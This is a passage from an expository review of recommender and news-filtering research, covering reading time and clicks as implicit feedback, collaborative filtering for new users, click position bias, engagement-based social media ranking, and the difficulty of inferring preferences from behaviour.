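They tried four ways of setting the time. The simplest used 11 seconds for everybody, which was the median display time in a sample of 412 pages. The second used a separate median for each group of tasks, ranging from 4 seconds for jobs and funding to 29 for teaching. The third used a median for each student, ranging from 4 to 49 seconds, and the last used one for each combination of student and task. The table shows how much the share of highly rated pages in the top ten rose or fell compared with the 11-second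 rule.

| Pages used as feedback | Adjusted for task | Adjusted for person | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6% | +17% | +6% |
| 5 | −1% | +5% | +10% |
| 10 | +35% | −15% | +3% |
| 15 | +15% | −22% | +5% |
| 20 | +44% | −20% | −2% |

Adjusting for the task improved results, while adjusting for the person made results worse, and both effects were statistically significant from the tenth page on. The exact percentages are less certain because, after 20 pages, each average covered only 11 to 14 combinations of student and task, depending on the method.

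The harm is surprising because the students differed greatly, with one keeping pages open for an average of 6.5 seconds and another for 42.5. White and Kelly suggested several explanations, including that display time may not reliably indicate relevance for every individual and that the median may be a poor way to set a personal threshold.

Sparse data probably contributed. The sample had 412 pages, an average of 59 for each of the seven students, and some students had viewed far fewer pages than others. With nine groups of tasks, there were on average fewer than seven pages for each combination of student and task group. Some combinations had none, so White and Kelly used the student's overall median for those.

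A personal threshold also combines viewing times from that person's different tasks. One student's median viewing time was 43 seconds for news and weather, 8 for shopping and 20 overall. With a threshold of 20 seconds, the program would ignore a shopping page the student viewed for 15 seconds, which was long for shopping, and accept a news page viewed for 25 seconds, which was short for news. White and Kelly thought different people doing the same kind of task might behave more alike than one person doing different tasks.

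Adjusting reading times for each person seems to work better when everyone is doing the same task. Kelly and Teevan describe a 2001 study by Rafter and Smyth of 412 people who used a job-listing site. Rafter and Smyth replaced implausible reading times and then compared each remaining time with that person's average. The adjusted times predicted which jobs people would apply for or email to themselves better than the raw times did. On a site with only one main task, a person's average mostly reflects how fast they read. Each person in the analysis had also viewed at least 15 jobs. However, the improvement may have come partly from replacing the implausible times, so the study does not show how much the personal adjustment helped.

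White and Kelly's task adjustment depended on the students naming their tasks and assigning pages to them, and on one of the researchers sorting the pages into the nine groups by hand. An agent that had to guess the task from behavior would sometimes guess wrong and apply the wrong threshold. White and Kelly suggested asking users to choose their current task from a short list, but acknowledged that people used to simple search boxes might not want the extra step.

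### From many readers to one

A correlation found across many people can justify comparing articles by their average reading time. If individual reading times have a standard deviation of 25 seconds, the average for 100 independent readers has a standard deviation of only 2.5 seconds. Interruptions and differences in reading speed largely cancel out if they affect all the articles about equally. The correlation can also give an agent a first guess about a new user.

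Reading time is much weaker evidence that a particular person liked a particular page. Suppose that reading time and ratings both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, which many researchers would call strong. Someone who spends one standard deviation longer than average on a page will probably rate it above average, but there is still a 28% chance that they will rate it below average.

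The correlation may not hold within any one person's reading. If one reader spends about a minute on every page and rates nearly everything 4 out of 5, and another spends 15 seconds and rates nearly everything 2, long visits go with high ratings across the two readers, but the times do not show which pages either reader preferred. Kelly and Teevan classed the studies by Morita and Shinoda and by Claypool and colleagues as research on groups, so the two studies' overall results cannot show how many participants had reading times that correlated with their ratings.

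Anatagonomy's first test compared each person's scrolling with their own grades. Scrolling went with higher grades for everyone who scrolled, but the size of the difference ranged from almost nothing to 57 points. An agent that gave every scroll the same value would correctly infer that most of these readers had some interest, but would badly misjudge how much.

The agent can find out by asking its user for a few ratings. In a follow-up to their six-day experiment, Sakagami and Kamba let readers of the 10-point version correct an article's score whenever they wanted to. Readers corrected an average of six articles, and the program's rankings became as accurate as those based on hand scores for every article, just as quickly. They had added this option after a participant said that people sometimes read an article to the end before finding it irrelevant. Without a correction, the program would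 have counted the scrolling as a sign of interest.

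## News and music filters: new users and changing interests

A filter that learns from one reader alone, as Anatagonomy did, needs that reader to supply every example. Collaborative filtering spreads this work across many users by predicting what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. But it still has no data on a new user, and what it learns later can go out of date when the person's interests change.

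### Finding people who agree

*GroupLens: An Open Architecture for Collaborative Filtering of Netnews* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described one way to do this. It introduced the system that Konstan and colleagues later tested in public. The method assumes that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. In this invented example, Ana and two other readers have rated articles on a scale of 1 to 5, and the program has to predict Ana's rating of the fourth article.

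| Reader | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Cleo | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Ben's ratings of the first three articles rise and fall with Ana's, so their correlation is 1. Cleo's correlation with Ana is −0.5, because Cleo tends to like what Ana dislikes. Each reader's ratings of those articles averaged 3. Ben rated the fourth article 1 point above his average, and Cleo rated it 2 points below hers. The program takes an average of these differences, weighted by the correlations, and adds it to Ana's average: 3 + (1 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−2)) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 4.3. Cleo's low rating raises the prediction as much as Ben's high one does.

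If Ana had rated only one article, the filter could not calculate a correlation between her ratings and another reader's. Two readers who have rated only two articles in common always have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, unless either of them gave both articles the same rating. A reader with two ratings will therefore seem to match many others perfectly, but most of these matches will be due to chance.

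The first person to rate an article also gets nothing in return. GroupLens cannot predict ratings for an article nobody has rated, so readers benefit from letting others rate first. In a four-person pilot at the University of Minnesota, a newsgroup about movies had so many articles that nobody was willing to read even a quarter of them, and the pilot soon dropped it. All four people said the predictions were not very useful at first but eventually matched their interests fairly well. Even in the public trial, users gave each rated article an average of no more than about two ratings.

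Shardanand and Maes (1995), in *Social Information Filtering*, described the same problem in Ringo, a music recommender opened to the public in July 1994. New users received a list of 125 artists to rate from 1 ("pass the earplugs") to 7. The list included frequently rated artists, so that users' ratings would overlap, and randomly chosen ones, so that no artist would go unrated. In the first weeks, many users wrote to complain about Ringo's recommendations. As more people joined, users increasingly called its recommendations "unnervingly accurate".

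Having more members only partly solved the problem for new users. Many people were disappointed by their first recommendations and had to rate one or two more rounds of artists before Ringo worked well for them. Shardanand and Maes concluded that they needed a better way to find the artists whose ratings would reveal most about a person's taste.

Until a new user has rated enough items, a program can use other users' average rating of an item as its prediction. In Ringo, these predictions were off by an average of 1.3 points, only slightly worse than the 1.1 points of the best personalized method. But for the artists people most want to find or avoid, those they had rated 1, 2, 6 or 7, the error was 1.8 points with averages and 1.2 with personalized predictions.

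Relying on average ratings also loses more accuracy in some subjects than in others. Konstan and colleagues found that in a humor newsgroup, average ratings correlated at 0.49 with individual readers' ratings, compared with 0.62 for personalized predictions. In a recipe newsgroup, the figures were 0.05 and 0.33. Averages therefore give some help to a new reader of jokes but almost none to a new reader of recipes.

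### Which questions to ask first

In *Getting to Know You* (2002), Rashid, Albert and colleagues compared ways of choosing the first items for a new user to rate on MovieLens, a movie recommender at the University of Minnesota. Asking about a movie that nearly everyone likes reveals little about the user, but most users cannot rate an obscure movie. The table uses three invented movies to show how these considerations conflict. It measures information by entropy, which CAP also used to choose the questions in its decision trees.

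| Movie | Have seen it | Liked it, of those who have seen it | Information in an answer (bits) | Expected information from asking (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular hit | 60% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Fairly well-known, more divisive | 40% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Obscure, very divisive | 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The last column multiplies the information in an answer by the chance of getting one. By this measure, the best movie to ask about is neither the best known nor the most divisive. Choosing by entropy alone failed in a pilot, where two people each had to look through several hundred titles before finding ten they could rate.

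Rashid and colleagues first simulated the sign-up process with past ratings from 7,335 users who had each rated at least 200 movies. They hid a user's ratings, selected between 30 and 90 movies to present, and revealed any ratings the user had given those movies. The program then predicted the user's other ratings. They measured effort by how many of the presented movies the user could rate, and accuracy by the average gap between predicted and actual ratings.

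One strategy was to ask each user about movies often seen by people who had also seen the movies that user had already rated. It found by far the most movies that users could rate, but predictions based on 57 of these ratings were only about as accurate as predictions based on eight ratings of randomly chosen movies. Rashid and colleagues suspected that the strategy concentrated on clusters of similar movies. Someone who likes one *Star Trek* movie has probably seen and liked the others, so asking about all of them adds little information.

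The most accurate strategy multiplied popularity by entropy, and popularity alone came a close second. Entropy alone was worst on both accuracy and effort.

The live test covered 351 people who joined MovieLens over ten days. The site showed them pages of ten movies until they had rated at least ten. It assigned each person who agreed to take part one of three strategies for choosing the movies, and gave everyone else its existing, mostly random selection.

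| How the site chose movies | Started | Gave up | Average pages for those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 91 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Similarity to movies already rated | 92 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Popularity and entropy | 92 | 13 | 4.0 |
| Mostly random | 76 | 16 | 7.0 |

The page counts leave out the people who gave up, so they probably understate the effort. The mostly random group is also hard to compare with the others, because its members had declined to join the experiment.

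Rashid and colleagues concluded that combining popularity with entropy gives better predictions but requires more effort from users. Their evidence is weak because they measured accuracy and effort on different versions of the strategy. In the simulation, popularity dominated the combined score, so the strategy chose almost the same movies as popularity alone. For the live test, they used the logarithm of the number of ratings, which gave entropy more influence. They did not measure the accuracy of that version, so we don't know what users gained from the two extra pages. The results give good reason to start with popular movies and avoid obscure ones, but they don't show how far a designer should go in choosing more informative questions.

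### Two models of one reader

A program doesn't have to wait for similar users if it analyzes the items themselves. About half of the agents that Middleton classed as social combined this approach with other people's ratings. Analyzing the items is particularly useful for news, because each day's stories become stale before many people have rated them.

Billsus and Pazzani (1999), in *A Hybrid User Model for News Story Classification*, described News Dude, an animated character that read news stories aloud. They built it at the University of California, Irvine, as a step toward a car radio that would learn its driver's interests. Listeners could interrupt a story to say that it was interesting or uninteresting, that they already knew about it, or that they wanted more.

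News Dude turned each judgment into a score. A story the listener called interesting scored 0.7 plus 0.3 times the proportion heard, so one called interesting halfway through scored 0.85. An uninteresting story scored 0.3 times the proportion heard, and a story scored 1 if the listener asked for more. Listening time could adjust a score but not override the listener's judgment, since an uninteresting story could score at most 0.3.

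News Dude kept two models of each listener. The short-term model stored the last 100 rated stories and compared their words with those of each new story, giving more weight to words that were rare in other stories. If any were similar enough, it predicted the new story's score by averaging theirs, weighted by similarity. News Dude could therefore start following an event after the listener had rated a single story about it.

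News Dude sharply lowered the score of a new story that was almost identical to a stored one, on the assumption that the listener already knew the news. Later data supported this rule. People were more likely to open a story the more it resembled one they had liked, but beyond a certain level of similarity they became less likely to open it. Someone who skips a near-duplicate may do so because they already know the news, not because they have lost interest.

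When no stored story was similar enough, the program used the long-term model. This model used all of the listener's ratings to estimate how each of about 200 common news words, such as the names of countries and terms for crime or sport, affected the chance that a story was interesting. It made a prediction only if at least three words supported the same prediction. Otherwise, the program gave the story a default score of 0.3.

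Ten people tested News Dude for four to eight days and rated about 3,000 stories. The two models together predicted their ratings better than either did alone. Billsus and Pazzani reported in *A Personal News Agent that Talks, Learns and Explains* (1999) that using listening time did not significantly change how many stories the program classified correctly, but it raised the share of interesting stories among the five top-ranked ones by about 8%.

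### Ratings on the web, clicks on a handheld

Billsus and Pazzani (2000), in *User Modeling for Adaptive News Access*, tested a similar pair of models in the Daily Learner, a news service. Its web version learned from ratings. A version for the Palm VII, a wireless handheld computer, learned only from what people opened. A story scored 0.8 if the reader opened it and 1 if they requested every page, while skipping a headline counted against the story. If someone opened nothing, the program recorded nothing, since the connection might have failed.

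Clicks on this device were unusually good evidence of readers' interests because they cost money. Once readers had used up their monthly allowance, a page of about 512 bytes cost roughly ten cents.

The table shows the results for one week. Precision is the share of stories the program labeled interesting that actually were, and recall is the share of all interesting stories that it found.

| Model | Web precision | Web recall | Palm precision | Palm recall |
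|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 68% | 45% | 29% | 25% |
| Long-term | 67% | 44% | 26% | 23% |
| Both | 72% | 56% | 32% | 29% |

On the web, combining the two models improved recall more than precision, which makes sense if each could judge stories the other could not. Only 18% of Palm stories counted as interesting, against 58% on the web. Precision was therefore about 1.8 times the base rate on the Palm and only 1.2 times on the web, although the Palm figures were much worse in absolute terms.

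Billsus and Pazzani also combined precision and recall into one score, F1, which was 63 for the two models together on the web. F1 is a poor measure of success here, because a program that called every story interesting would have scored about 73 without filtering anything out.

Their live tests on the Palm are more convincing. For two weeks, users received stories in a personalized order on some days and in the Yahoo! News editors' order on others. The stories they opened were in position 4.2 on average in the personalized order and 6.7 in the editors' order. In a second test, each screen mixed two personalized choices with two from the editors. Readers opened 19% of the personalized stories and 13% of the editors'. These results show that the program had learned something about which stories people would open, but no one asked readers whether they were glad they had opened them.

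### A week of earthquake news

Suppose Ana uses News Dude and rates 20 stories a day. An earthquake strikes the city where her sister lives. Ana listens to a whole story about it and calls it interesting, so it scores 1. The next day, a story about the rescue effort has a similarity of 0.5 to the first story and 0.25 to an old one about building regulations, which scored 0.1. If both earlier stories are similar enough to count, the rescue story's predicted score is (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1) / 0.75 = 0.7, so one rating has put earthquake news near the top of her list.

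For seven days, Ana listens to two earthquake stories a day and gives them all the top score. Then her sister gets home safely, and Ana stops wanting the news. Each day she now stops two earthquake stories a tenth of the way through and calls them uninteresting, which gives each a score of 0.03. The short-term model holds five days of her ratings, so the earlier top scores drop out gradually. If all the earthquake stories are equally similar to one another, the predicted score for another one falls to 0.81 after the first day, then 0.61, 0.42 and 0.22. The model picked up the interest after one rating but takes four days to rank the topic below the default of 0.3.

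Old ratings affect the long-term model for even longer. Before the earthquake, Ana had rated 1,000 stories and found 300 interesting. The words "disaster", "rescue" and "victims" had each appeared in 2 of the interesting stories and 8 of the others. If all three words appear in every earthquake story, each has now appeared in 16 interesting stories and 16 others. A month later, a story about a ferry accident contains the same three words. Before the earthquake, the model would have estimated about an 8% chance that this story would interest her. It now estimates about 84%. The estimate changes so much partly because the model treats the three words as independent evidence, although they came from the same few stories.

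Ana could correct this by asking News Dude to explain the recommendation. It would list the words responsible, and she could reject that explanation. In the ten-person trial, Billsus and Pazzani found that using such criticisms raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. But News Dude stored each rejection as an uninteresting story made up of only those words. While that story remained in the short-term model, it could lower the ranking of any other story containing them, so Ana might miss news of a disaster she wanted to follow.

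### Noise, a new interest or a temporary need

CAP had to learn faster than its users' habits changed. News Dude could adapt that quickly, within a day, but its speed did not show why someone had chosen an unusual story. The choice could be a slip, passing curiosity, the start of a lasting interest, or a temporary need like Ana's. Billsus and Pazzani warned that interests are "neither static nor consistent", and that a person might rate the same list differently on another day.

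Suppose a reader who has always ignored chess opens a story about it. An agent might assign a 50% probability that this is noise, 30% that it reflects a temporary need and 20% that it reflects a lasting interest. The reader has a 10% chance of opening the next chess story if the first click was noise, and a 60% chance if it reflected either kind of real interest. If the reader opens the next story, the probability of noise falls to 14%, while that of a temporary need rises to 51% and that of a lasting interest to 34%.

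The second click has made noise unlikely, but a temporary need is still one and a half times as likely as a lasting interest. More clicks that week would not change that ratio, because they are equally likely under either explanation. A click a month later would favor a lasting interest, if a temporary need would have passed by then. An agent that adapts after one or two clicks does so before it can get this evidence.

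The agent has no record of a new user's past behavior on any topic, so it can't tell when a choice is unusual and may base its first profile of that person on a temporary need. Asking about popular items would not prevent this if the answers reflected what the person needed that week.

Letting interests fade can limit the damage. Billsus and Pazzani describe a personalized newspaper called PZ that gave each topic "energy", which ran down unless the reader showed further interest. When the energy ran out, PZ deleted the topic. It would have dropped the earthquake topic without Ana having to reject story after story, but it might also have dropped a sport that she follows for only two months a year.

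The agent could also ask the user how long an interest is likely to last. Ana could have said on the first day that she wanted earthquake news until she heard from her sister, but someone who has just discovered chess may not know yet how long the interest will last.

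## Clicks and engagement: when the system chooses what the user can choose from

The Daily Learner learned from the stories its readers opened, but it also determined which headlines they saw first. Someone who opened the top story might have wanted to read it, or might have opened it only because it was at the top. Search engines and social media feeds have this problem with almost every click, because people can click only on what the system shows them.

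### The pull of the first result

Joachims, Granka and colleagues measured this effect in web search in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), which extended work first reported in 2005. They asked Cornell University students to answer ten questions using Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and recorded their eye movements. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more.

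Google may have put the better result first, or the students may have trusted its order. To find out which, Joachims and colleagues tested another 22 students. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected that the results had been altered. Separate judges saw the results in random order and ranked them by how promising their summaries looked.

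The table combines the normal and swapped groups. It counts the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Judges' opinion | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First result better | 34 | 2 |
| Equally good | 20 | 4 |
| Second result better | 15 | 9 |

The students did choose the second result more often when it was better, but even then most of them clicked the first. When the two results were equally good, the first got five times as many clicks. A search engine that counted each click as a sign of quality would rate the first result much higher and keep it at the top, where it would collect still more clicks.

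Clicks also depended on the alternatives. Students who saw the reversed pages looked further down and clicked at an average position of 4.03, compared with 2.66 on normal pages. They still chose worse results, which averaged 2.45 on the judges' ranking, where 1 is best, compared with 2.10 for the normal group. A click therefore shows that a result looked better than the others the person had noticed, but the result may not have been good.

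News sites add further cues, such as like counts. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose from lists of ten articles with random positions and like counts. Both helped explain which articles people chose, although neither contained any information about the article. On a real site, the counts come from earlier readers, whose choices depended on where the article appeared.

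### Reading clicks as comparisons

Joachims and colleagues proposed using clicks only to compare results. A clicked result counts as better than any result above it that the person skipped. If someone clicks the first, third and fifth results, the third counts as better than the second, and the fifth counts as better than the second and fourth.

The rule works because people usually read from top to bottom. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. So when they skipped a higher-ranked result, they had usually seen it.

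In the first part of the study, these comparisons agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. Guessing would have agreed 50% of the time, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Agreement stayed at about 80% or more when the researchers swapped or reversed the results. When judges read the full pages instead of the summaries, the comparisons agreed with them 78.2% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time. Some disagreement with these judges is expected, since people have to click before they can read the page.

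Another rule, which treated a clicked result as better than an unclicked one immediately below it, agreed with the judges even more often, 84.1% of the time. But a user who clicked the first result every time would have produced 62.4% agreement, because Google had already put better results higher. When the results were shown in reverse order, the rule's agreement was only 70%. A learner can therefore score well by reproducing the order it started with.

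The first rule avoids this because all its comparisons favor a lower result over a higher one. But it produces no comparisons from a click on the top result, however satisfied the user was, or for pages that the search engine never showed.

A second search can supply some of the missing evidence. Someone might search for "oed", click nothing, then search for "oxford english dictionary" and click a result. Joachims and colleagues inferred that this result was better than the top two from the first search, and such inferences agreed with the judges about 84% of the time. These inferences were possible because the user had asked for a different set of results. Someone scrolling through a social media feed has fewer ways to ask for different posts.

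### What Twitter users said about the posts chosen for them

Social media platforms usually rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes. In Twitter's experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

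In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people wanted the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based feed, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users saw both sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

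Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues scored the answers as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". The standard deviation on this scale cannot exceed 1, so the gain was at most equivalent to six tweets in a hundred moving from "indifferent" to "yes". Users rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones.

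The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier. The ranking had therefore selected posts that provoked reactions, and those reactions poorly predicted which political posts people said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side hardly changed. This feed may suit people who want a pleasant experience, but it will disappoint anyone who hopes that social media will expose people to opposing views.

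The third feed chose from only about twenty tweets, and engagement-based ranking had selected about half of them. It might have included more civil posts from political opponents if more had been available. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favor of those without hostility. This greatly reduced the hostile content without showing users more from their own side. But the researchers, rather than the users, decided how to break the ties.

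People can click on news outside their stated interests without regretting it, because a short list of interests won't cover every election or storm they will want to read about. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But the overall match between interests and clicks was only moderate, at 0.45 on a measure where 1 means identical proportions.

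### Experiments that changed the feed

The Twitter audit compared feeds at one moment, whereas *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed people's feeds for six months. Its 9,386 participants installed a browser extension for Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). The extension gave each person either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives, most of which aimed to reduce hostility between political parties.

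On average, the alternative feeds reduced that hostility slightly. People using them spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. An engineer who saw only the time spent on X might have concluded that users were happier with the alternative feeds.

Most of the decline in reported experience came from two of the five rankings, one that added news articles and another that replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about each party. Dropping engagement as the goal does not by itself bring a feed closer to what its user wants, because the designer has to choose another goal.

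Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that a feed can also change the choices a system later learns from. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, and 11.7% of them followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch.

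Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this. People who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed followed conservative accounts about as often as those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues concluded that users keep following accounts that the algorithm introduced to them.

This complicates the comparison with a chronological feed. Such a feed seems to reflect deliberate choices because users decide whom to follow, but the algorithm may have influenced those decisions months earlier through what it showed them. Milli and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their audit. The influence isn't necessarily harmful, since one purpose of a recommender is to introduce people to things they would not have found on their own.

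### Two selves and one record

Engagement can mislead even people who want only to please a platform's users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have wanted more chips, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, who share one stream of posts or videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

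- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time an item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

The reflective self wants an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. It gains *v* − *W* from each. Once it has had enough, the user still stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these wastes time worth *W*. If the user visits the platform at all, then:

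items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The term containing *p* increases the number of items viewed and reduces their value. Let *v* be 3, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.8, so that the reflective self wants five items. The table shows the effect of making the content more moreish while keeping everything else the same.

| *p* | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
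|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 24 items and have a value of −9, so the reflective self doesn't visit. The platform's records would show engagement rising steadily until the user suddenly quit. Engagement peaks just before that, at 15 items, where the visit has a value of zero to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the value at the peak is always zero if only moreishness varies.

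Better content can produce equally long visits. If *p* is 0 and the reflective self wants nine items instead of five, the user views nine items and gains 18. In the table, when *p* is 0.8, the user also views nine items but gains only 6. Someone who knew only that visits grew from five items to nine could not tell whether the user's gain rose from 10 to 18 or fell to 6.

Moreish content is not always bad for the user, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, from 3 when *p* is 0 toward 4 as *p* approaches 1. The user's net value then rises from 10 to about 11.5 as *p* increases to 0.55, then falls, so increasing engagement helps the user only up to that point.

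Engagement can also mislead when no impulse is involved. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos replacing a short one. If each video is worth 1.5 instead of 3 and the user needs ten instead of five, engagement doubles while net value falls from 10 to 5. They proved that engagement is a fairly safe target if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, but a platform can't check either condition from visit length alone.

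The model shows that more engagement can mean less value, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that users can accurately predict what an average visit will be worth to them. The Twitter results are consistent with the model, since people may react on impulse to political posts they don't want. But people may also say in a survey that they dislike angry posts because they would like to be someone who dislikes them.

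Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This choice is reasonable for someone who keeps eating chips they had meant to leave, but the record of behavior doesn't require it.

### One click, three explanations

Ana's news app lists a celebrity divorce first, a rail strike second and the city budget third. She opens the divorce story. She may like celebrity news. She may have wanted to read about the strike but opened the first story out of habit. Or she may find such headlines hard to resist and later wish she had read about the strike.

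The app should respond differently in each case. If she likes celebrity news, it should show her more of it. If she opened the story out of habit, it should move the strike to the top. If she acted on an impulse, it should perhaps leave the divorce out. But all three explanations predict the click equally well. If the app starts by giving them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, those probabilities won't change after a hundred similar clicks on lists in the same order.

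Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the difficulty goes well beyond news apps. They imagined an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer has to divide this behavior into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases.

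Any reward function can fit the person's behavior if the observer pairs it with a planner that ignores what the person wants and always produces the observed actions. More observation cannot help, because the observer already knows all the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann also applied an earlier theorem to show how much harm this could do. Whatever an assistant does for the person, there is some reward function that fits the evidence and under which the assistant's result falls short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

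Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe it. An explanation that produces all of a person's behavior can't be much shorter than a description of the behavior itself. At least three useless explanations come close to that minimum:

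- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

A realistic explanation has to add which biases the person has, how strong they are and when they apply, so it will probably be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argued for this but didn't prove it. They did prove that every explanation has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and is systematically bad at getting it. By this measure, "Ana wants celebrity news and pursues it well" is hardly any simpler than "Ana wants to avoid celebrity news and pursues that badly".

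These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic explanation is very short. Even so, a preference for simplicity could easily lead an observer to the second explanation on the list, that people want to do exactly what they do. A platform that treats all engagement as a sign of what its users want makes much the same assumption.

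### What other evidence can add

Ana's app could learn more by swapping the positions of the divorce and strike stories, and by asking her in the morning what she would like to read that evening. The table shows what each explanation predicts in each case.

| Explanation | Divorce listed first | Strike listed first | Her answer in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes celebrity news | Divorce | Divorce | Divorce |
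| She opens whatever is first | Divorce | Strike | Strike |
| She acts on an impulse she regrets | Divorce | Divorce | Strike |

Swapping the stories tests for habit. If Ana still opens the divorce story, the probability that she likes celebrity news rises from 50% to 71%, and the probability that she acted on impulse rises from 20% to 29%. If she had also said in the morning that she wanted to read about the strike, impulse would be the only explanation left.

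One explanation remains only because the app considered just three. Ana might instead love celebrity news and be too embarrassed to admit it to an app, in which case she would also ask for news about the strike in the morning and open the divorce story in the evening. Both explanations fit all her behavior but call for opposite responses. To choose between them, the app's designers have to assume something about when people's choices reflect what they want.

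Armstrong and Mindermann did not think this made the task hopeless. People constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few such assumptions would let a program infer the rest from enough data. They cited earlier work in which programs inferred people's preferences along with specific biases, such as giving too little weight to the future.

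One modest but useful assumption is that the order of a list does not change which item a person would find most useful. Joachims and colleagues relied on something similar when they took a click on a lower result to mean that the person preferred it to the results they had skipped, and the judges' answers supported this interpretation. With this assumption, a news app can occasionally shuffle its stories to estimate how many clicks the top position attracts by itself.

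Another is that people usually mean what they say when they have no reason to mislead. A survey answer is also behavior, so the theorem allows for an observer who believes that every answer is false, but few people would accept that observer's conclusions. The way a survey asks still matters. For example, people can say "yes" to every tweet without giving anything up. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a survey in which people divided ten coins among eight posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Giving more coins to one post left fewer for the others.

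In the two-selves model, the length of a visit does not reveal how much of it was due to impulse, but asking users how many items they wanted to view can. If they say they wanted to view five items but viewed nine, impulse accounts for the other four, so *p*/(1 − *p*) = 4 and *p* = 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest comparing satisfaction with the length of visits. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish. They warn against just minimizing the time that users regret, because a platform could do so by driving everyone away.

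*You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that MovieLens members' guesses about how they would rate a particular movie predicted their later ratings better than all the system's other signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals reduced the prediction error by a quarter. Part of the reason may be that the system had already narrowed the members' choices. Most of the movies they rated were among the hundred it had ranked highest for them, and within that group its predictions hardly distinguished the ones they would like from the ones they wouldn't. A summary of a member's earlier guesses could not replace a guess about a particular movie, so the system would have to keep asking for new guesses, and members left most of its questions unanswered.

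## PTIME and CALO: combining what users say with what they do, and earning their trust

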